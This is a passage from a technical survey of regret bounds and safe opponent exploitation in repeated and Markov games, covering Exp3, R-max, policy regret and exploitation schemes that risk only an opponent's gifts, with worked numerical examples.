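4. It multiplies each weight by exp(γ × estimated payoff / K).

Dividing by the probability makes up for the rounds in which the agent did not try the action. Suppose an action would give a payoff of 0.6 and the agent plays it with probability 0.1. The estimate is 6 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so it is 0.6 on average. Exponential weights can therefore use the totals of these estimates in place of the true totals.

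The estimates vary widely, however, and would vary even more without the term γ/K, which keeps every action's probability above a minimum. This forced exploration also stops the agent from abandoning an action that gives low payoffs at first and high ones later. It applies however bad an action has been, whereas later work on safe exploration sets a minimum payoff during such trials.

The proof follows the sum of the weights, as for full feedback. The main difference lies in the squared estimates, which measure how far the agent can overreact to a single round. The estimate for action i has an average square of xᵢ²/pᵢ. Weighted by pᵢ and summed over the actions, this can be as large as K, whereas with full feedback it is at most 1. If G* is the total payoff of the best fixed action, Auer and colleagues obtain

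expected regret ≤ (e − 1)γG* + (K ln K)/γ.

The first term is the cost of exploring and the second the cost of learning slowly. Since G* is at most T, the best γ for a known horizon is √(K ln K / ((e − 1)T)), which gives

expected regret ≤ 2√(e − 1) √(TK ln K) ≈ 2.62 √(TK ln K).

Auer and colleagues round the constant up to 2.63. For K = 3 and T = 10,000, the agent explores at random in about 1.4 per cent of rounds, and its expected regret is at most about 476, or 0.048 a round. With full feedback, the bound was 74, or 0.0074 a round. The number of actions in the formula accounts for only a factor of √3 in this increase, and the larger constant accounts for the rest.

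In the coin game, where payoffs range from −1 to 1, these figures double. An agent with three unlabelled buttons can expect an average of at least −0.095 over 10,000 tosses, however the coin lands, and at least 0.105 if 60 per cent of tosses come up Heads. For an agent who knows the buttons and sees every toss, the corresponding minimums are −0.015 and 0.185.

Adding actions weakens Exp3's guarantee much more than the full-feedback guarantee. Going from three actions to 1,000 multiplies the full-feedback bound by 2.5 and the Exp3 bound by about 46. At 10,000 rounds, Exp3's bound for 1,000 actions exceeds the highest possible total payoff, so it guarantees nothing.

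Most of this regret is unavoidable. Auer and colleagues consider a game in which every action pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, except one that pays 1 slightly more often. The agent has to try each action many times to find the better one, and trials of one action give no information about the others. They choose an advantage of √(K/T)/4, which is too small for any rule to detect in time, and show that expected regret is then at least √(KT)/20 when T ≥ K. The factor of √(ln K) between this lower bound and the upper bound remained until Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck removed it in 2009 with a different rule.

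### From the best action to the value of an unknown game

A rule with low regret against the best fixed action is also safe, by the inequality behind Hannan's and Blackwell's results. Auer and colleagues use it to bound the shortfall in Baños's problem. Their player knows only how many actions it has and the range of the payoffs. It does not know the horizon either, so it restarts Exp3 whenever the estimated total of some action outgrows the current guess. With payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected total payoff over T rounds is at least

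vT − 8√(e − 1) √(TK ln K) − 8(e − 1)K − 2K ln K,

where v is the mixed max-min value. For three actions the average shortfall is at most about 0.195 after 10,000 rounds and 0.019 after a million. The opponent may have any number of actions, since the bound depends only on the player's own.

The original theorem for Exp3 assumes that the environment fixes all payoffs in advance. In a game, the payoffs depend on what the opponent has seen. Auer and colleagues state that their results still hold in this case, but leave the "easy but lengthy" check to the reader.

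A bound on the expected payoff still allows very bad runs. Because Exp3 divides by small probabilities, its estimates vary so much that actual regret might reach the order of T^(3/4). Over 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000, while √T is 100. The variant Exp3.P adds a bonus to each estimate, larger for actions the agent rarely plays, which makes the agent unlikely to underestimate the best action.

For three actions, Exp3.P has a regret of at most about 3,730 after 10,000 rounds with probability 99 per cent. That is 0.37 a round, which is close to useless when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After a million rounds the bound is 0.04 a round. A version that restarts over ever longer blocks is universally consistent with probability one, so it gives the player in a pseudo-game the long-run floor that Baños proved, plus anything more that the best fixed action would earn.

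### Learning the table when the opponent's moves are visible

Exp3 ignores the opponent's moves even if the agent can see them. But an agent that sees both moves and the payoff learns about one entry of the payoff table, and it can use that information whenever the same pair of moves comes up again. O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020), in *Stochastic matrix games with bandit feedback*, study this case for zero-sum games with a fixed table and noisy payoffs. They measure regret against the value of the game, so they require safety but not consistency.

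Their main rule follows optimism in the face of uncertainty. For each entry, the agent computes an upper confidence bound (UCB), which is the average payoff seen so far plus a margin that shrinks with more observations. It then plays the max-min mixture for the table of these bounds.

If every entry of the optimistic table is at least as high as the true one, its value is at least v. The agent's mixture therefore promises at least v against any move. The agent can fall short of this promise only if it has overrated some of the entries it is likely to hit. But each time it hits one, it sees a new payoff and the margin shrinks. The opponent can't keep exploiting the same error. With true entries between 0 and 1, K actions for the agent and M for the opponent, the regret against the value is at most

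1 + 2√(MKT ln(2MKT²)).

For K = 3, M = 2 and T = 10,000, this is about 2,240, or 0.22 a round. The guarantee is much weaker than Exp3's and gets worse as the opponent gains actions. But in simulations by O'Donoghue and colleagues, optimistic rules did better than Exp3 on random tables, both against copies of themselves and against an opponent who knew the table and the agent's current mixture. They attribute this to the fact that Exp3 cannot drop actions that are not part of any plausible solution of the game.

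Optimism matters more here than it does without an opponent. Thompson sampling, a popular method for ordinary bandit problems, draws a table at random from the agent's current beliefs and plays the best strategy for that table. O'Donoghue and colleagues show how an informed opponent can defeat it:

| Agent's action | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 |

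The agent assigns equal probability to r = 1 and r = −1, and the true value is 1. Action 1 is then always better and secures 0. If r were −1, the max-min strategy would mix the two actions equally. The agent draws r = −1 in half of all rounds, so it plays action 2 in a quarter of all rounds. Because the opponent always plays 2, the agent never learns r, and its average payoff stays at −0.25. An optimistic agent never learns r either, but it assumes that r = 1, plays action 1 and loses nothing.

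Exp3 does better than the optimistic player against weak opponents. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays scissors 60 per cent of the time and rock and paper 20 per cent each, an Exp3 player learns to play rock and earns 0.4 a round. The optimistic player learns the payoff table, settles on playing each action a third of the time and earns 0 on average. If the opponent changes its habits, the optimistic player still averages 0, while the Exp3 player loses until its weights adjust.

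Only the hardest tables force a regret of order √T, so researchers have more recently looked for bounds that depend on the table. Arnab Maiti, Kevin Jamieson and Lillian Ratliff proved in 2023 that an agent with two actions, facing an opponent with two, can keep its regret against the value to a power of log T on any given table, whatever the opponent does. They also proved that Exp3 and the UCB rule cannot do this. The result is surprising because the agent can estimate the max-min mixture only to within about 1/√T. Their rule picks mixtures against which the opponent must either reveal information about the table or give the agent more than the value.

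In 2025, Shinji Ito and colleagues obtained logarithmic regret in larger games whose payoff tables give each side a single best action to settle on. But their result assumes that both players use the same learning rule, so it gives no protection against a hostile opponent.

### Seeing the opponent but not the payoffs

*Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) considers an agent who sees every move of its opponent but no payoffs, not even its own. The paper builds on Copycat, a rule by Feldman and colleagues that secures the value in symmetric zero-sum games. In these games, such as rock-paper-scissors, both players have the same actions and swapping their moves reverses the payoff, so the value is 0.

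Copycat keeps the agent playing a against b about as often as it plays b against a. If the agent has played rock against paper 30 times and paper against rock 30 times, the payoffs from those 60 rounds cancel, whichever action wins. When the two counts are close for every pair of actions, the agent's average payoff is close to 0.

Blackwell's theorem explains why an agent can keep the counts balanced against any opponent. Let the vector contain, for each pair of actions, the difference between the two counts per round. If the agent knew the opponent's probabilities for the next round, it could play with the same probabilities, and both orders of each pair would be equally likely. All the expected differences would then be 0. This meets Blackwell's condition, so the agent can force the average differences towards 0 even without knowing the opponent's probabilities.

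An agent can do far better if it knows how its opponent chooses actions. Blum and Dutz study opponents who know the payoff table but follow a predictable bias, in games where every payoff is 1, 0 or −1 and every action beats some action and loses to another. One such opponent always plays a best response to the agent's previous move. If the agent plays each of its n actions once, the opponent's replies show the agent an action that beats each of them. After n + 1 rounds, the agent can predict each of the opponent's moves and knows an action that beats it. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent wins every round from the fifth onwards. Against an opponent who expects the agent to play its least-used action next, the agent wins every round from round 3n onwards, which is the ninth round in rock-paper-scissors.

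This advantage depends on using the opponent's bias to find out which actions win. Blum and Dutz give an example with six actions in which the agent instead adopts a payoff table that fits every move the opponent has made, and plays the best response according to that table. The agent expects to win every round, but it ties one round in three and loses the other two. Because it sees no payoffs, nothing it observes contradicts its table. Its average payoff is −2/3, while Copycat would have secured about 0 without using a table.

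## 2002–2026: environments in which actions change what comes next

Exp3 and the optimistic rules are designed for games with the same payoff table in every round. In a Markov game, also called a stochastic game, the current state determines the table, and the two players' actions together determine the payoff and the chances of each next state. A move with a high payoff now can lead to a state where all payoffs are low. Agents can still secure the max-min value without knowing the game in advance. Consistency is much harder, because matching the best fixed policy in hindsight can take exponentially long.

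### The value of a game with states

Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953. Suppose that a zero-sum game lasts H rounds, which make up one episode. One finds its value by working backwards from the end, where nothing remains to be earned and V_{H+1} = 0. In round h and state s,

V_h(s) = val of [u(s, a, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V_{h+1}(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and "val" is the mixed max-min value of the table in brackets, with a row for each action a of the agent and a column for each action b of the opponent.

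Consider two rounds, the first of which is matching pennies. If both sides choose Heads, the second round pays the agent 2 whatever happens. Otherwise it pays 0. The table for the first round, including what follows, is:

| Agent | Opponent shows Heads | Opponent shows Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet Heads | 1 + 2 = 3 | −1 |
| Bet Tails | −1 | 1 |

An agent that bets Heads with probability q expects 4q − 1 against Heads and 1 − 2q against Tails. These are equal at q = 1/3, so the max-min value is 1/3. The bonus makes the agent bet Heads less often, because the opponent now has more reason to show Tails. An agent that ignored the second round would bet Heads with probability 1/2 and secure an expected payoff of only 0.

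### R-max

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) gave a simple rule that secures nearly the max-min value of an unknown Markov game. The agent sees the state, its payoff and the opponent's action after each round. It knows in advance only the number of states and actions and that payoffs lie between 0 and a given maximum, Rmax.

The agent keeps a model with one entry for each combination of a state, an action of its own and an action of the opponent:

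1. It marks every entry as unknown. In the model, an unknown entry pays Rmax and leads to a fictitious state that pays Rmax forever.
2. It computes the max-min policy of this model for the next T rounds and follows it.
3. It records the payoff and the next state each time a pair of actions occurs.
4. When it has seen an entry often enough, it marks the entry as known, replaces the fictitious transition with the observed frequencies and returns to step 2.

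E3, an earlier algorithm by Kearns and Singh for single-agent problems, switched explicitly between exploring and exploiting. Brafman and Tennenholtz doubted that this could work in a game, where the opponent influences which states and entries come up and can therefore block exploration. An R-max agent never has to choose between the two. Its model is at least as favorable to the agent as the true game, so the model's max-min value is at least as high. If the opponent keeps play within known entries, the agent earns about what it expects, because the model is accurate there. If play reaches an unknown entry, the agent may earn less than it expects, but it learns about that entry.

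For a given pair of policies, the average payoff in the model can differ from that in the true game only on paths that pass through an unknown entry, and by at most Rmax. So in any block of T rounds, either the agent's expected average payoff is within α of the best it could guarantee, or the agent has at least an α/Rmax chance of reaching an unknown entry. With Rmax = 1 and α = 0.05, every block in which the expected average falls more than 0.05 short has at least a 5 per cent chance of producing a new observation. The agent needs only a limited number of observations, so it can have only a limited number of such blocks.

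With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent comes within 2ε of the best guaranteed average payoff after a number of rounds polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. T is the mixing time, the number of rounds an optimal policy needs to bring its expected average payoff within ε of its long-run level. An agent that doesn't know T can try T = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Brafman and Tennenholtz measure the guarantee from the worst starting state because a learner may fall into a trap before it has learned to avoid it.

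A polynomial bound can still be enormous. With N states, the proof requires about (4NT·Rmax/ε)³ observations of each entry, which is 512 million for two states, T = 10, Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.1. The agent may never learn some entries because the opponent avoids them, but this doesn't push its payoff below the max-min value.

### Securing the value without seeing the opponent's moves

An R-max agent must see the opponent's moves to know which entry in the payoff matrix it has just observed. *As Safe As It Gets* (Kuminov and Tennenholtz, 2008) removes this requirement for games in which each of the agent's actions pays a different amount against each of the opponent's moves.

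Suppose that in some state, action 1 yields either 3 or 7 and action 2 yields either 2 or 9, depending on the opponent's hidden move. The agent doesn't know whether the 3 belongs with the 2 or with the 9, so it occasionally tries an action at random and counts the results. If action 1 yields 3 in 70 per cent of its trials and action 2 yields 9 in 70 per cent of its trials, the 3 and the 9 belong to the same move. The opponent can hide the pairing only by using both moves equally often, but then the pairing doesn't affect the agent's average, which is 5 for action 1 and 5.5 for action 2. The competitive ratio, by contrast, does depend on the pairing.

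With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's expected average payoff reaches (1 − ε)V(T) after polynomially many rounds. V(T) is the highest average payoff the agent could guarantee by restarting the game every T rounds. The algorithm requires positive payoffs, deterministic transitions and a "reset" action that gives a payoff of 0 and returns the game to its starting state. Kuminov and Tennenholtz note that without the reset, trying an unknown action once could trap the agent in a worse part of the game.

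### Average payoffs in a game that never restarts

Many games have neither episodes nor a reset. Wei, Hong and Lu (2017), in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, study an agent that plays a single endless game and sees the opponent's actions. In each phase of their algorithm, UCSG, the agent estimates the transition probabilities from its records and puts a margin of error around each estimate. It then picks the game within these margins that has the highest max-min value and plays that game's max-min policy. A new phase starts when the agent has doubled its observations of some combination of a state and the two players' actions.

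The regret against the game value depends on how easily the agent can move between states. Let S be the number of states, A the number of action pairs and D a limit on the expected time to get from any state to any other. If this limit holds however both players act, the regret after T rounds is of order DS√(AT), apart from a term that hardly grows with T. If the agent is only guaranteed to have some policy that meets the limit, whatever fixed policy the opponent uses, the regret is of order (DS²AT²)^(1/3). The second bound grows faster with T. After a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

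Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues obtained the √T rate under the weaker condition. At the start of each phase, their agent draws one set of transition probabilities from its current beliefs and plays the max-min policy for that draw. But their bound is on Bayesian regret, which averages over the games that the agent initially considered possible, so it can be low even when the agent isn't safe in some of those games. In O'Donoghue and colleagues' example with an unknown payoff r, Thompson sampling earns 0.25 a round less than the value if r = 1 and 0.25 more against the same opponent if r = −1, so its Bayesian regret is zero even though it isn't safe when r = 1.

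### Why the best policy in hindsight is out of reach

Regret against the game value can be negative if the opponent is weak, as *Decentralized model-free reinforcement learning in stochastic games with average-reward objective* (2023) points out, so a low figure doesn't show that the agent has exploited its opponent. For consistency one needs a higher benchmark. In a game with episodes, the natural choice is the best fixed policy in hindsight. If the agent uses policy μₖ and the opponent uses νₖ in episode k, the regret over K episodes is

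max over μ of Σ [V(μ, νₖ) − V(μₖ, νₖ)],

where V is the expected payoff of an episode. This benchmark takes account of how actions change later states within an episode.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, proved that an agent that can't see the opponent's actions may need a number of episodes exponential in H to approach this benchmark. Their construction resembles a combination lock. Each step has two rooms, labelled 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions. A secret code of H bits, the same in every episode, determines the right action in each room. Before each episode, the opponent tosses a fair coin for every step to decide which of the next two rooms is on the correct path. The right action leads into that room and the wrong one into the other. Only an agent that follows the correct path to the end gets the high payoff.

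Coin tosses determine which room is correct, so the agent sees a random sequence of 0s and 1s whether its actions are right or wrong. Its only useful information is the payoff at the end, which reveals almost nothing unless every action was right. This makes the problem as hard as a bandit problem with 2^H actions, and the regret is at least of order min{√(2^H·K), K}. With 20 steps there are about a million codes, so no method can expect to find the right one in 10,000 episodes, even though the fixed policy that follows the code would have earned the high payoff every time.

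The opponent in this game could also steer the agent away from the high payoff in every episode. The max-min value is therefore the low payoff, and an agent who never finds the code still secures it.

For this lower benchmark, Tian and colleagues gave an algorithm whose regret grows as K^(2/3). The agent runs a separate bandit learner, similar to Exp3, for each state and step. After each action, it gives that learner the immediate payoff plus an optimistic estimate of the value of the next state. The agent doesn't need a model of the transitions, which it couldn't learn without seeing the opponent's actions. It also gives recent observations more weight, because the opponent may have changed its policy.

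For large K, the regret is of order H²(SA)^(1/3)K^(2/3), where A now counts only the agent's own actions, so the number of opponents doesn't matter either. The bound is the same for three opponents with ten actions each, who have 1,000 joint actions, as for one opponent with two actions. But the rate is slow, and halving the average shortfall takes eight times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under a √K bound.

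### Seeing the opponent's actions, or its whole policy

Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) proved in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* that the difficulty remains even when the agent sees the opponent's actions. An opponent with a memory can imitate a decision problem in which the agent sees only clues to the true state. After each of the agent's actions, the opponent plays the next clue as its move, with the probability that clue would have had in the imitated problem given the episode so far. Seeing the opponent's moves therefore gives the agent only the clues. Since some problems of this kind take exponentially long to learn, regret against the best fixed policy can be of order min{K, 2^H} even in a game with a few states.

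Liu, Wang and Jin obtain nearly the same bound even for an opponent who needs no memory. Before each episode, the opponent picks at random from H policies that depend only on the current state and step. The agent sees the opponent's moves but not which policy produced them.

If the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode, the agent can keep its regret to order √K against the best policy that depends only on the current state and step, even if the opponent's own policies use the full history. If the benchmark includes policies with a memory, this works only when the opponent chooses from a small set of policies. Computation is a separate obstacle. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020), by Yu Bai, Chi Jin and Tiancheng Yu, had already linked learning the best response to an opponent with a memory to learning parity with noise, a problem with no known fast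 algorithm. Liu, Wang and Jin show that low regret remains computationally hard even if the agent knows the game and the opponent draws from a small known set of policies and reveals each one afterwards.

### A benchmark between the two

In February 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues proposed, in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, a benchmark between the game value and the value of the best policy in hindsight. It is the max-min value, except that at each state the imagined opponent may use only the policies that the real opponent used. If the opponent never changes policy, the benchmark equals what the best response would have earned. For example, if the opponent always shows Heads in single-round matching pennies, the benchmark is 1 per episode.

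The benchmark falls quickly once the opponent varies its play. If the opponent shows Heads in 900 episodes and Tails in 100, the benchmark drops to 0, although always betting Heads would have earned 800. An agent can therefore meet the benchmark and still miss a large, obvious gain.

Their algorithm adapts to the opponent without advance knowledge. Its regret is of order √K against an opponent with a fixed policy, at most √(LK) if the opponent changes policy L times, and K^(2/3) in the worst case. The same four researchers improved the worst case to √K in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026).

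They also explain why the earlier approach does no better than K^(2/3). Suppose that a state in the second round gives the agent a loss of 0 for 990,000 episodes and then a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000. The average of all past losses ends at only 0.01, so the change barely affects the agent's first action. If the agent averages only the last W episodes, it loses about W through slow adaptation and about K/√W through noisy estimates. These two losses balance at W = K^(2/3), where each is about K^(2/3).

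The new algorithm avoids this trade-off by keeping a collection of candidate tables of state values and learning which ones to rely on. But with ten states, five rounds and 1,000 episodes, the collection may contain up to 10^37 tables. It is an open question whether an agent can reach the √K rate with a feasible amount of computation.

The rates now known for games with episodes are:

| What the agent sees of the opponent | Shortfall from the game value | Regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight |
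|---|---|---|
| Nothing | √K, or K^(2/3) with an efficient algorithm | Exponential in H |
| Its actions | √K | Exponential in H |
| Its actions, and its policy after each episode | √K | √K if the benchmark policies have no memory, but computationally hard |

The 2026 papers describe low regret as well established for agents that see the opponent's actions. The results they cite for this, including those of Wei and colleagues, measure regret against the game value.

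### Opponents who react

Comparison with the best policy in hindsight still treats the opponent's policy in each episode as fixed, even if the opponent chose it in response to the agent's earlier actions. A low-regret rule can therefore go wrong quickly, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the earlier payoffs (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 if only one defects), defecting earns at least 1 more than cooperating against either move. Under the exponential rule with η = 0.1, the weight on cooperating therefore shrinks relative to the weight on defecting by a factor of at least e^0.1 each round. After 50 rounds, the agent cooperates less than 1 per cent of the time. Tit-for-Tat copies these defections, so cooperation breaks down.

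*How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* (de Farias and Megiddo, 2003) proposed judging strategies only by what they earn while the agent is following them. The agent has a list of strategies, called experts. In phase i, it picks an expert at random with probability 1/i, and otherwise picks the one with the highest average payoff so far. It follows an expert for one round the first time it picks it, two rounds the second time, and so on.

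The growing phases give the opponent time to respond. Against Tit-for-Tat, suppose that the agent switches between always cooperating and always defecting and stays with each for n rounds:

| Rounds in the phase | Average from cooperating | Average from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 20 | 2.85 | 1.2 |

Defection looks far better in one-round phases, because the agent profits from cooperation it earned earlier, but cooperation does better when phases last four or more rounds.

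De Farias and Megiddo prove that, against any opponent, the agent's long-run average payoff is almost surely at least as high as each expert's long-run average in the rounds when the agent followed that expert. The agent is therefore safe if one of the experts plays a max-min strategy. To do as well as the best expert would have done alone, the agent also needs a condition they call flexibility, which requires the average payoff from following an expert to settle at a level that doesn't depend on what happened before. Tit-for-Tat is flexible towards constant cooperation and constant defection because it responds only to the last move, but an opponent who punishes one defection forever is not flexible.

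They use matching pennies to show that the agent needs some such condition. The opponent fixes a secret string of s moves and tosses a fair coin for the first s rounds. If the agent's moves match the string, the opponent makes the same losing move in every later round. Otherwise it keeps tossing the coin. One expert plays the string and wins every later round. An agent that has to guess the string has a 1 in 2^s chance of matching it. Unlike in the combination lock of Tian and colleagues, it can't try again.

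### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, built the opponent's reactions into the definition of regret. An agent's policy regret is the total it would have earned by playing one action throughout, with the opponent reacting to that action, minus the expected total it did earn. Against Tit-for-Tat, always defecting has a policy regret of about 2 a round but an ordinary regret of zero. Arora and colleagues note that an agent can lower its ordinary regret by provoking the opponent, because this makes every alternative look worse.

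No rule can keep policy regret low against every opponent. If an agent has K actions, it must play at least one of them first with probability 1/K or more. The opponent can give a payoff of 0 forever if the agent starts with that action, and 1 forever if it starts with any other. The agent's expected policy regret then grows by at least 1/K per round. Its ordinary regret is zero, because after the first round all actions always give the same payoff.

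The agent can do much better if the opponent remembers only the last m actions. Arora and colleagues turn any bandit algorithm with low ordinary regret into one with low policy regret by repeating each chosen action for τ rounds and giving the algorithm the average payoff. Only the first m rounds of each batch depend on earlier choices. If R(J) bounds the original algorithm's regret over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

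τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

Longer batches reduce the influence of earlier choices but leave fewer decisions to learn from. For Exp3, the best batch length gives regret of order T^(2/3).

Tit-for-Tat has m = 1. With two actions, a million rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, the agent should repeat each choice about 47 times, which keeps its policy regret to at most about 42,700. Scaled to the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, this bound is 0.21 a round, so the agent averages at least 2.78.

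Low policy regret doesn't imply safety, however. In matching pennies, an opponent might always show the opposite of the agent's last bet. Always betting Heads or always betting Tails then earns about −1 a round. An agent that always bets Heads has almost no policy regret, although it could have secured an expected 0 by tossing a coin. Its ordinary regret is about 2 a round, because betting Tails would have won against the moves the opponent actually made. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret, and in this example it does not. The agent can restore safety by adding "toss a fair coin" to the actions in the benchmark, since this earns an expected 0 against any opponent. In other games it would have to add the max-min mixture, which it can compute in advance only if it knows the payoff table.

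## 2004–2025: exploiting a weak opponent without giving up the guarantee

In 2005, Rob Powers and Yoav Shoham proposed that a learner pick a target class of opponents, play nearly as well as possible against that class, and secure the max-min value against everyone else. This criterion adds little to universal consistency when the opponents have fixed habits. But the class may also include opponents who react to the learner's moves, such as Tit-for-Tat, and against them the best fixed action in hindsight is a poor benchmark.

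### Testing for a class of opponents

The agent must meet both demands to within ε, with high probability, after a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the precision required. A third demand is that, when playing a copy of itself, the agent should earn about as much as in a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy). No other equilibrium should be better for both players.

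Powers and Shoham's first algorithm targets stationary opponents, who draw every move from the same probability distribution. In a trial period, the agent commits to the action that would yield the highest payoff if the opponent gave its best reply. It then compares how often the opponent played each move early and late in the trial. If the frequencies are close, the agent treats the opponent as stationary and plays the best reply to them. If they differ, it keeps its opening strategy as long as this has earned the expected payoff, and otherwise switches to best replies. Whenever its average payoff drops too far below the max-min value, it falls back on the max-min strategy.

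The fallback protects the agent's average payoff but not its winnings. Suppose the agent has averaged 0.2 over 1,000 rounds of matching pennies when the opponent starts winning every round. If the agent tolerates an average of −0.05, it falls back only after 264 losses, and by then it has lost its winnings of 200 and another 64.

Doran Chakraborty and Peter Stone (2010) targeted opponents whose moves depend on the last few rounds. Their agent needs to know only an upper limit on the opponent's memory. It treats the most recent moves as the state of a decision problem, looks for the shortest memory length that predicts the opponent well, and then explores much as R-max does. Against Tit-for-Tat there are four states, one for each pair of previous moves, and the agent can learn that steady cooperation gives the highest payoff. Long memories are harder to handle because two players with two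 actions each can produce 1,024 five-round histories.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Against an opponent outside the target class, these criteria promise only the max-min value, however badly that opponent plays. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm (2015) dropped the class and instead limited what the agent may risk. Let the shortfall of a mixed strategy α be v − min over y of u(α, y), i.e., how far its worst expected payoff lies below the max-min value v. The agent keeps an account k, which starts at 0, and repeats three steps:

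1. Among the strategies with a shortfall of at most k, it picks the one that does best against its current model of the opponent.
2. It draws an action from this strategy and sees the opponent's move y.
3. It adds u(α, y) − v to the account.

The account can't become negative, because a strategy with a shortfall of at most k earns at least v − k. After T rounds, the account equals the agent's total expected payoff minus Tv, so that total is at least Tv for every T, however wrong the agent's model is.

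Suppose the opponent in matching pennies has a third move, Pass, which pays the agent 0.5 whichever side it bets on. The max-min value is still 0. The agent believes its opponent favours Heads, and with an account of k it can bet Heads with probability (1 + k)/2, capped at 1.

| Round | Account before | Probability of betting Heads | Opponent's move | Expected payoff | Account after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
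| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Pass | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Heads | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Heads | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | Tails | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | Tails | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | Heads | 0 | 0 |

The opponent's mistake in round 1 gives the agent a gain that it can risk by acting on its model of the opponent. When the opponent switches to Tails, the agent loses that gain and returns to the fair coin toss.

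The account must record expected payoffs, because actual winnings may be luck. Suppose an agent in ordinary matching pennies stakes its actual winnings. In the first round it chooses by tossing a fair coin, and wins 1 half the time. After a win it always plays Heads, and an opponent who knows the rule plays Tails. After a loss it tosses the coin again. Its expected total over the two rounds is −1/2.

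Without the Pass move, the agent can never start exploiting its opponent. A fair coin toss has an expected payoff of 0 whatever the opponent plays, so the account stays at 0 even if the opponent always shows Heads. The account also stays at 0 in Heads, Tails or Out, where every max-min strategy earns exactly 0 however the coin lands. Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that an agent can exploit its opponent at no expected risk only if the game allows the opponent to make mistakes against a max-min strategy. They call such mistakes gifts.

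They tested several rules of this kind in Kuhn poker, a three-card game with one round of betting. Rules that risked the gifts won significantly more than a rule that only chose among max-min strategies. Against strong opponents who changed their play, all the safe rules did significantly better than an unprotected best reply.

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, had already used such an account, adding an allowance of β/t in round t, where β is the gap between the max-min value v and the lowest possible payoff. The allowance lets the agent act on its model from the first round, without waiting for a gift. Its expected total over T rounds falls short of Tv by at most β(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T), which is about 9.8 for 10,000 rounds of matching pennies.

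They tried this on 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, each with its own way of predicting its opponent. One program at a time supplied the model for the account and played 1,000 games against every other competitor in each of 50 tournaments. The account significantly raised the scores of 15 programs. Four scores fell, but none significantly. Five of the original programs had lost overall, but all 24 won overall with the account. A player that chose at random, which is the max-min strategy, had placed 20th of 25 in the original field.

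### Floors for games too large to solve

An agent needs to know v to keep such an account, but it can't compute v in large games such as two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10^161 decision points. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) therefore replaces v with the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting strategy. This makes the method usable with an approximate solution, but it guarantees only that solution's worst-case payoff, which can be lower than v.

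*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) also starts from a known strategy, but uses a fixed budget ρ instead of an account. If the starting strategy guarantees v_ref, every strategy x that the agent plays, including those it plays only to gather information, must satisfy

min over y of u(x, y) ≥ v_ref − ρ.

This limits the loss in each round but not the total. With ρ = 0.05, an agent whose model stays wrong could lose 500 over 10,000 rounds relative to v_ref.

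Another way to relax the worst-case assumption is to rule out some of the opponent's strategies. In *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, the agent considers only a set of strategies that contains the opponent's true one with high probability. The agent's expected payoff is then above the max-min value with high probability, though no longer with certainty.

### The price of a safe action

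These methods guarantee the agent a minimum payoff, but they don't limit how much more it could have won. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) offers a search method for large games that can move gradually between safe and exploitative play. However, *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method's regret against the best fixed strategy may still grow in proportion to T.

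With full feedback, an agent can avoid this problem by limiting its regret to a constant against one chosen action and to about √T against all the others. Lattimore (2015) proved in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* that this is impossible under bandit feedback.

A coin game with only two buttons, Bet Heads and Out, shows why. Suppose that betting earns either Δ or −Δ per round on average, and the agent doesn't know which. It needs about 1/Δ² bets to find out, and if the coin is unfavourable, these bets cost about 1/Δ in total. An agent that may lose at most B relative to Out can therefore detect an advantage only if it is larger than about 1/B. An advantage of just under 1/B, missed for T rounds, costs about T/B. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors, the options are:

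| Permitted loss against Out | Smallest advantage it can detect | Gain it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 |

Lattimore's theorem covers any number of actions. Let Bᵢ be the worst-case expected regret against action i. Up to constant factors, a rule can achieve the regrets B₁, …, B_K if and only if, for every action i,

Bᵢ ≥ min{T, Σ T/Bⱼ}, where the sum runs over all actions j other than i.

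With three actions and 10,000 rounds, the agent can keep all three regrets at about 141. For a regret of 10 against the first action, it has to accept about 2,000 against each of the others. The algorithm's regrets may exceed these figures by a factor of 252, so the formula is a better guide to how the regrets trade off than to their actual size.

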